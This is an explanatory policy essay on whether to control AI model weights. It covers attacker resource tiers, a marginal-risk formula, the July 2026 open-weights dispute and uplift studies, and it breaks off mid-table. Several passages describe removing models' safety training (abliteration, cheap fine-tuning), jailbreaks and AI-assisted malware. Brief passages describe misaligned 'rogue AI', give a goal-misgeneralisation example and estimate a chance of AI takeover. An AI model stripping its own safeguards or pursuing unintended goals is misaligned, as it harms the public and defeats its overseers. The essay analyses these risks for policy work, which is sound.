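# Controlling AI Model Weights: Attacker Resources, Rogue Actors and the Limits of Nuclear Deterrence Analogies

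## Model weights, attackers and deterrence: the terms of the argument

Control of AI model weights is a policy question about who may hold the files that make up a powerful AI model, and on what terms. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help. A developer can keep the weights secret and sell access to the model as a service, or publish them for anyone to download. The usual argument for control is that a model that can help find a drug or defend a computer network can also help find a poison or break into a network. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on the attacker, since a lone hobbyist, a criminal gang and an intelligence service have very different resources. The debate also relies heavily on comparisons with nuclear policy, both the treaties that limit the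 spread of nuclear weapons and deterrence between the states that have them.

### What the holder of the weights holds

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. During training, software runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, developers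 prepare the model for use and usually train it to refuse harmful requests.

A trained model's weights are stored as a set of files. The model card for *Kimi K3*, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the technical term for the weights and a few related numbers. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, because Moonshot stores most of them at low precision.

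According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, someone who has the weights still needs two things: the architecture, which is the plan of how the network's layers fit together, and computing power to run the model. An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so five dollars would pay for roughly 750,000 words. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

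Those figures are for 2023 models, and a price per word doesn't show the upfront cost of the hardware. Kimi K3 in its published form needs a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, or a comparable machine from AMD, just to fit into memory. A company can buy or rent such a server, but most hobbyists will not. At the other extreme, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a phone, which East African farmers use to diagnose sick cassava plants where there is no signal.

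Changing a model costs far less than making one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open models under a presidential order, lists several methods. The main one is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples. Others, which need no new data, compress the weights, remove some of them or merge two models. Developers also modify their own models before release. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), three weeks of extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence before the French company published the weights in October.

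Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made a model refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects against such tampering about ten times as well as defences added later. Filtering may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

### Closed and open models

The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send their requests to those servers. The developer can therefore read a request, block the answer, suspend the account, fix a flaw for every user at once, or take the model down. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and has the service write code to evade antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues note that the provider can disrupt this malware by closing the attacker's account. The provider cannot do this if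 the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine, because no account is needed.

Publishing model weights is also irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people go for open-weight models, can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers but doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Mistral released one of its earlier models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no central operator can stop them. Authorities still have some control over the largest models, because these mostly run in commercial data centres, whose owners can refuse customers.

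The labels "closed" and "open" are both imprecise. Users jailbreak closed models by finding wordings that get past the safeguards, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service. Open-weight models are seldom open source in the full sense. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition requires. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough. A closed model can also become open through a leak. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

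The best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. The lag may be somewhat longer in cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, while Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven in an analysis covered by Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in practice, but on these numbers, keeping one closed model secret withholds a given ability for months rather than years, unless the developers of open models hold back as well.

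### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Many everyday objects are dual-use, such as kitchen knives. AI models are a difficult case because a peaceful request and a harmful one can be identically worded.

An AI model that can work out why a laboratory's virus culture keeps dying would help a team developing a vaccine, but it would also help someone growing the virus to hurt people. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Good advice alone is not enough to make a weapon, and some experts hold that the need for equipment and regulated materials, along with the difficulty of the procedures, remains a serious obstacle for a novice.

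The overlap is even closer in software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched real programs for security flaws. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, along with others that were unintentional. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a flaw, and differ only in whether they then repair it or exploit it. Developers of closed models can try to tell the two apart, and some offer certain products only to organisations they have vetted, but nobody can vet the users of a model that is free to download.

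Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a dual-use model than with other available means. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing their performance on a task. Similarly, marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists without it. NTIA compares an open release with closed models, older technology such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. It adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not justify publishing another.

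### Grading attackers by their resources

Uplift differs from actor to actor, so the argument needs a way to grade actors. RAND devised a scale for the narrower purpose of protecting weights from theft, with five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five categories for protecting the research know-how behind the weights.

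| Tier | Typical actor | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones attacking at random | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
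| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (insiders have far less) | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, on standard operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
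| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. Each tier includes the capacities of those below it, and an operation with thirty people and $3 million falls somewhere between OC3 and OC4. The titles and typical actors are only illustrations, and the figures take precedence where the two conflict.

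The rows grade operations, not types of people. A skilled hacker group works at OC2 when it looks for any poorly secured target, and at OC3 when it spends months on a single one. The level of a state's operations varies too. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, probably because a hundred OC4 operations at their upper budget limit cost as much as one OC5 operation.

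OC3 is unusual because it combines two different kinds of attacker, crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher. The researcher has far less money and staff than a syndicate, but already has access to systems that the syndicate would need months to reach. RAND put the two together because defending against either takes similar investment, even though the measures differ.

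The scale is also limited as a general measure of danger. Downloading an open-weight model takes no ability to steal, so OC1 and OC5 attackers can obtain the same file. They still differ in what else they can bring to an attack, but the table is at best a rough guide to that, since ten excellent hackers may not know how to grow a virus.

### Two meanings of "rogue"

Writers on AI use "rogue" for two things. A rogue actor is a person, group or state that refuses to follow the rules, such as a gang that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, or a government that signs an agreement but keeps training models in secret. In these cases the AI system does what its users want. A rogue AI is a system that acts in ways its operators did not intend, even though the operators may be law-abiding.

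The underlying fault is usually called misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. Such an error is harmless in a game but might not be in a system that controls cloud servers or a power grid.

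Misuse by people and loss of control over an AI system can overlap, since a person might deliberately set a system to escape human control. They usually call for different remedies, though. A government can threaten a gang or another government with consequences, but it is much less clear what it would mean to threaten a piece of software.

### Punishment, denial and non-proliferation

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards with retaliation, sanctions or prison. For the threat to work, the defender must be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker must believe the threat and have something to lose. Mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, is the extreme case and depends on further conditions.

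Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Examples include locked server rooms, up-to-date software and the checks that some companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The defender does not need to know who the attacker is, and the same measures may still stop an attacker who would not be deterred by threats.

Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon or capability from spreading to more holders. It concerns possession rather than use, and states pursue it through treaties, inspections and export controls. Guarding a closed model's weights is a way to pursue non-proliferation through denial, that is, by trying to make theft fail. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government can no longer limit who holds it. If the government fears an attack, it has to rely on punishing the attacker or making the attack harder to carry out.

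## The case for controlling weights, premise by premise

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer or a government has to decide beforehand whether a model is too dangerous to release. The argument for control has five premises:

1. The model gives its holder a dangerous ability.
2. The feared actor lacks that ability and cannot get it elsewhere.
3. That actor could use the weights.
4. A control would keep the weights away from that actor.
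5. The harm averted exceeds the benefits lost, including the benefits to defenders.

All five premises have to be true of the same actor. It is easy to picture a hobbyist when judging the second and a government when judging the third, and so to imagine one actor with the hobbyist's ignorance of biology and the government's laboratory.

### Three attackers, five premises

Suppose a developer has a new model that is ahead of anything the public can download. The premises then come out roughly like this:

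| Premise | Lone individual | Organised group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous ability | True if someone has removed the safeguards | True, since a skilled team can remove them | True, and a state can also retrain the model on secret data |
| 2. No other source | Mostly true | True outside the group's own expertise | Mostly false |
| 3. Able to use the weights | Doubtful for very large models and for laboratory work | Mostly true | True |
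| 4. Control keeps them away | True while the weights stay unpublished | True if security holds against criminals and insiders | Doubtful |
| 5. Harm averted exceeds benefits lost | Depends on how many people try | Depends on the field and on the defenders | Doubtful, unless a small gain leads to enormous harm |

The first premise concerns what a model can do, which depends on who has worked on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. It distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on ready-made jailbreaks, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources like the developer's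 own. Weaker actors can use what stronger ones produce, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Attackers differ most on the second premise. A state that employs weapons scientists and hackers can get most of what a model offers in other ways, while an untrained person has few alternatives. Marginal risk measures this premise, and the result depends on what one compares the model with. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss models for harmful uses before the company published their weights in August 2025, and compared them with closed models and three Chinese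 open ones. They did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology, and that the rival open models still did about as well.

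Zhang warns that laboratories which assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". Even Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, uses two baselines. It defines its danger thresholds against a world without generative AI, but when the company decides whether to deploy a model, it also considers what other public models can do. A model can therefore cross the threshold for dangerous help with weapons and still count as adding little risk if a competitor's public model has already crossed it.

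Comparing each release with the last also fails to show how small increases add up. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the single release. For example, if ten successive releases each raised a criminal group's chance of success by half a percentage point, each would look acceptable beside its predecessor, but together they would raise it by five points.

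On the third premise, the largest open models need a data-centre server, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This conclusion is slightly at odds with their point about ordinary users downloading stripped models. Ordinary users could rent a server or wait for a smaller model with the same ability, but neither would help them much with the physical work a biological weapon requires.

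Whether the fourth premise is true depends on both the control and the attacker. Leaving the weights unpublished keeps them from most individuals, who have no means of stealing them. But a criminal group may recruit an employee, and a leading intelligence service may defeat any security a company can afford. Once the developer publishes the weights, the premise is false for everyone.

### Adding up the risk

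The fifth premise requires an estimate of the harm, and a simple formula gives the structure of one:

**Added risk = the sum, over all classes of actor, of (number trying) × (chance of success with the weights − chance without) × (harm per success)**

Because of the subtraction, a class of actors that would succeed anyway contributes nothing, however dangerous it is. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that each actor tries once a year and every success does the same harm.

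| Class | Number trying | Chance without the weights | Chance with the weights | Added successes a year | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Groups | 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 80% |
| States | 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 7% |

Without the weights, states would carry out 3.0 of the 3.3 successful attacks a year, making them by far the most dangerous class here. But the weights barely change what a state can do, so states account for only 7% of the increase in successful attacks. Individuals' chances of success double, but from almost nothing. Groups account for most of the increase because they are competent enough for the help to matter and still have a lot to gain from it.

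With other inputs, a different class ranks highest. In the next table, one unit of added risk equals the harm from one successful attack by a group.

| Change to the example | Individuals | Groups | States | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Groups, 80% |
| 10,000 individuals try | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Individuals, 61% |
| The weights raise a state's chance to 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | States, 52% |
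| A state's success does 20 times the harm | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | States, 59% |
| Groups already have a chance of 0.038 from another open model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Individuals, 53% |

The last row might describe a model small enough to run on a laptop, released when groups can already run a larger one on a server. The smaller model would add little for those groups, and most of the new risk would come from people who could not run the larger one.

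The formula treats the number of actors who try as fixed, but an easier attack may attract more attackers. If the weights also raised the number of groups from 20 to 30, the groups would add 1.0 successes a year instead of 0.6. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its models of nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, and lets AI change all four. The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, so the groups' advantage in the invented example is not a general rule.

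Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine cases, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the rest. Estimates for biology rest on even less evidence. Google DeepMind, in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons highly uncertain, for lack of historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to work on first. The formula seems too uncertain to support much more than that at present. Uplift trials can help estimate the chances of success, but no trial can measure how many people would try.

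### Saying who the attacker is

The formula needs a row for each class of attacker, and many developers have not said which classes they mean. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. The search covered two fields, cyberattacks and the four kinds of weapon in Google DeepMind's report.

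Magic, a developer of coding models, gave the most specific description. Its policy considers a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing power trying to break critical infrastructure. Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert" in the weapons field, and Microsoft's describes a "low-skilled actor" in the cyber field. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Zhang also found that most of the detail came from developers of closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of the kind. Yet open-weight developers are the ones who can't correct a mistake after release. Published policies may leave out assumptions that a company's testers use internally, but outsiders cannot check those.

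Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill at running and modifying AI models
- prior knowledge of the harmful field, such as virology
- organisational capacity, from a lone actor to an institution
- operational infrastructure, meaning the equipment and facilities already to hand
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time horizon, from less than a day to more than six months

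Each attribute has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four. Each level of RAND's OC1 to OC5 scale combines staff, time and money, which suits its purpose of grading thieves but makes some attackers hard to place. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone with less than $1,000, but has several months and access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal gang of five that has up to $1 million and rented hacking tools, but wants its money within a week and knows little about its targets.

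The student and the gang could both be called moderately capable, but they need different things from a model. The student already knows the biology and might want help with planning, so a test should give the model to trained biologists and set them a planning task. The gang lacks knowledge of its targets, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up research on them.

The levels rest on uneven evidence. For money, Zhang draws on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. There are few cases at the top. One is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million in today's money on making the nerve agent sarin. All these attackers worked without AI, which may change what a given sum can buy. The six attributes also describe capacity and leave out motive, so they can help estimate an attacker's chance of success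 but not how many attackers will try.

### The people who would gain most are poor thieves

Google DeepMind is unusual in naming both the attackers who would gain most from a model and those who could steal it, and the two groups differ. Its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons concerns "low to medium resourced actors". Better-resourced attackers need the help less. But the company considers the less-resourced actors, who would gain most, unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3, the tier of major criminal groups and insiders. The second premise is true of these less-resourced actors, and so is the fourth, even with fairly ordinary security.

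On this reasoning, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended only Security Level 2 for such a model. RAND numbers its security levels to match its attacker tiers, so Level 2 should stop most OC2 attacks. The current version of the framework, dated 17 April 2026 in an update to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), keeps the reasoning but raises the recommendation to "Security Level 2+". The additions can include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the change because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

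The extra measures target roughly the OC3 attackers set aside in the original reasoning. This is sensible because the person who steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A disgruntled employee with no interest in weapons could post the files online, or a gang could sell them, so the weights have to be secured against anyone who might pass them on.

Publication and theft also differ in how many attackers they equip. In the invented example, publication reaches every class of attacker and adds 0.75 successes a year. A state that steals the weights and keeps them to itself adds only 0.05. A one-in-ten chance that the stolen copy leaks to everyone else raises that to 0.12. So the developer could avert more than four-fifths of the added risk just by not publishing, even if it could not stop the state from stealing the weights.

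That changes if a state's success does twenty times the harm. Publication then adds 1.70 units of harm, 1.00 of them from states, and withholding the weights without securing them against states averts little more than a third of the total. What developers publish should therefore matter most to people who mainly fear amateur bioterrorists. Those who mainly fear hostile states have a reason to pay for very strong security only if those states could not build a comparable model themselves.

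Google DeepMind's reasoning on cyberattacks is different, because it accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks. It still recommends only Level 2+. It argues that defenders could respond with automated defences and society could adapt, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. Here a developer of closed models relies on the idea that AI helps defenders, which is also a central argument for open weights.

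### The dispute of July 2026

The release of China's Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over these questions in July 2026. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend and the list eventually passed 200 names, but Anthropic did not sign.

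The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they reject prohibition. They argue that open models spread the economic gains of AI, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because people can break into or misuse them, and because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

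Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. The government could do this whether or not it published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that powerful models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will have faults in their own alignment. Open weights may make this worse, he wrote, but a rule for American businesses would not help, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be running an American business.

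The argument for controlling weights fails at a different premise for each of the two fears. A state that can build its own model has another source, so the second premise is false and guarding weights is of little use. Amodei instead wants to restrict what goes into the model, by keeping advanced chips from China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. For misuse by individuals and groups, the first three premises may be true, but the fourth is false because the proposed ban would apply to the wrong people. Here he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepts that this testing would have to be global and include China, whose agreement he thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten it too.

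The blogger Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, objects that advocating what amounts to a ban on open weights is advocating a ban. The objection is partly right. A test protects people only if failing it has consequences, and for an open model the obvious consequence is that the developer is barred from publishing it. Open and closed models also would not fare equally under the same tests. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its safeguards are so easy to remove. Still, a rule that blocks only the models that fail a test is narrower than a ban on all open models, and Amodei allows that training methods might make capable open models safe enough to pass.

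Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to Axios, also accused Anthropic of protecting its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker competition from open ones, as Amodei acknowledges. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips on which companies run open models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't settle which side is right.

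### Whether broad access favours defenders

Amodei and the signatories agree more than they seem to, including on the economic value of open models. They disagree about who gains more from a powerful model that anyone can download. The signatories expect defenders to gain more, but Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will.

The case for defenders is strongest in software. A company can run an open model on its own machines and search its code and network records for signs of attack, without sending sensitive data to a supplier. NTIA gives the example of Security-BERT, a threat-detection model that its developers made by fine-tuning an open model. Defenders who rehearse attacks also need the tools that real attackers use. Once someone repairs a flaw in a shared program, every user can install the repair.

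The last of these advantages shrinks as problems become harder to fix, according to Seger and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), and depends partly on how many extra people publication brings to the search for solutions. Publication often favours defence in ordinary software. For AI, Seger and colleagues cite the tentative conclusion of Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the balance will probably tilt towards attackers as models become more capable. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every weakness, and that defenders of critical systems cannot yet trust AI tools enough to rely on them.

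Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The danger is a forecast about future models, but the difference in speed is real. Vaccines need trials and factories, so they can't be released overnight as a software fix can, and giving more people the weights would do little to speed up either step.

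The signatories show that defenders need access to capable models, but not that they need open weights, because a developer can give vetted organisations access without publishing the weights. Open weights then add something only for defenders whom the developer overlooks or turns away, or who cannot send their data outside. There may be many of them, especially among volunteer programmers and in poorer countries, and a single supplier can raise its prices or fail. An estimate of the harm from controlling weights should count these defenders, but the signatories give no estimate.

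A developer can also give defenders access to a model first. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled conditions, other users then gained access through the company's service, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote this account, which does not report how many flaws the partners fixed in the meantime. Giving defenders a head start makes sense for flaws they can repair within weeks, but a head start of weeks would help little against a new virus.

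The formula can account for defenders if the chance of success with the weights is estimated after defenders have used them too. In the invented example, the weights raised a group's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.04. If defenders used the same model to repair enough flaws to lower that chance to 0.008, publication would prevent attacks. The same release could reduce the risk from hackers while increasing the risk from bioterrorists, so a general claim that openness favours attackers or defenders is unlikely to be right.

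Benefits to safety research also belong in the fifth premise, and they can change the answer even where attackers gain. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of those expected deaths come from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt puts that increase at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain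 and depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the AI companies could study the weights directly, and the public would see what AI can do, which might make humanity less likely to lose control of far more powerful systems later. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a slight reduction would outweigh a large number of deaths. A reader who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or doubts that outside research would do much to prevent one, should conclude the opposite from the same estimate of deaths. Greenblatt would not campaign for such releases, and expects them to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half. The benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers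 fuller access to their closed models.

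## What individuals and small groups gain from weights they can download

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year depends on how much a downloaded model would help people who want to cause mass harm and currently can't, which nobody has observed. These people must run the model, get past its safeguards, learn what to do, obtain materials, carry out the practical work, and then deliver the result to its victims. Failure at any step can stop the attack, so help with the early steps may achieve nothing if a later one remains unsolved. Small attackers have more to gain from help with cyberattacks, which require no cultures, chemicals or laboratory skill.

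### Running and retraining the model

Tse and colleagues conclude that the cost of hardware leaves the largest open models mainly to well-resourced attackers, but this depends on how much work the attacker wants from the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices in a laboratory free use of leading AI models for eight weeks. The novices sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens in all, which would cost about seven dollars at RAND's price for 2023 models. Someone who only wants advice needs only a tiny share of a rented server. However, the server's owner might notice what the advice is about, so a careful attacker has a reason to want a private machine.

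Running an open model doesn't take as large a machine as it once did. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, so it needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many comparable models. The machine still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, they would take up about 280 gigabytes, less than a fifth of Kimi K3's size but far more than an ordinary home computer's memory. Beam is also weaker, scoring 48.5% on a molecular biology test against Kimi K3's 59.3%.

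Many popular models are much smaller than the largest ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten text models downloaded most from Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others. Small models store less knowledge, but each generation of them can do more. OpenAI's researchers warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the level the company calls High. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Hardware limits who can run the newest and largest models, but the same abilities later appear in models that more people can run.

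Retraining a model costs far more than running it. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could further train a published one. Acting as the attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to answer harmful questions, search the web and spot errors in laboratory protocols. The retrained model beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and lost to it on the others. It also fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cyber.

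This was an attempt to estimate the worst a professional team could do, so it is indirect evidence about a lone individual. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, and other developers have already connected open models to web search. If the expensive part of the retraining added little, its expense is not much of a barrier to weaker attackers. However, OpenAI's team admits that its training data was limited and that a better effort might have got more out of the model.

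### Removing the safeguards

Weak attackers can already get many models with their safeguards removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An article in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, describes a pilot benchmark that compared open and closed models on terrorism-related requests. It found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, open models whose refusals someone has removed. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with only mild adjustments to the training, and the model kept its general abilities.

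Image models are the clearest case of weak actors gaining from open weights. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The model's output is itself the harm, and the user needs no materials or practical skill to produce it, so no other obstacle remains once the safeguards are removed.

Developers have tried to build open models that are harder to misuse. The most promising method is to filter the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material and an attacker has nothing to uncover. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and much less well for narrow topics or for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training that followed, although it also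 removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused an older filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss then did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut. Halving the material on a subject is much weaker than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the successes, but it does show that measures described as data filtering can have very different effects. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal information out of Beam's training data and left filters for particular harms to future models. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests, but that behaviour comes mainly from later training, which attackers find easier to undo.

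Even a thorough filter can't stop a model from reading a document that the user supplies or that it finds online, and web access was one of the two things that helped gpt-oss most in biology. It is also unclear how a filter could remove hacking skills without removing the knowledge that defenders need. Casper and colleagues write that, with enough data and training, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can only make this harder, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst that realistic tampering could do.

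### Knowledge on paper and skill at the bench

Two trials from February 2026 tested what a novice could do with a model that answers everything, and their results seem to disagree. One is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which was run for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and used only written and computer-based tasks.

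| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Written trial (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience | 57 novices, of whom 47 had a technical background and could program |
| Comparison | AI models and the internet, against the internet alone | The same |
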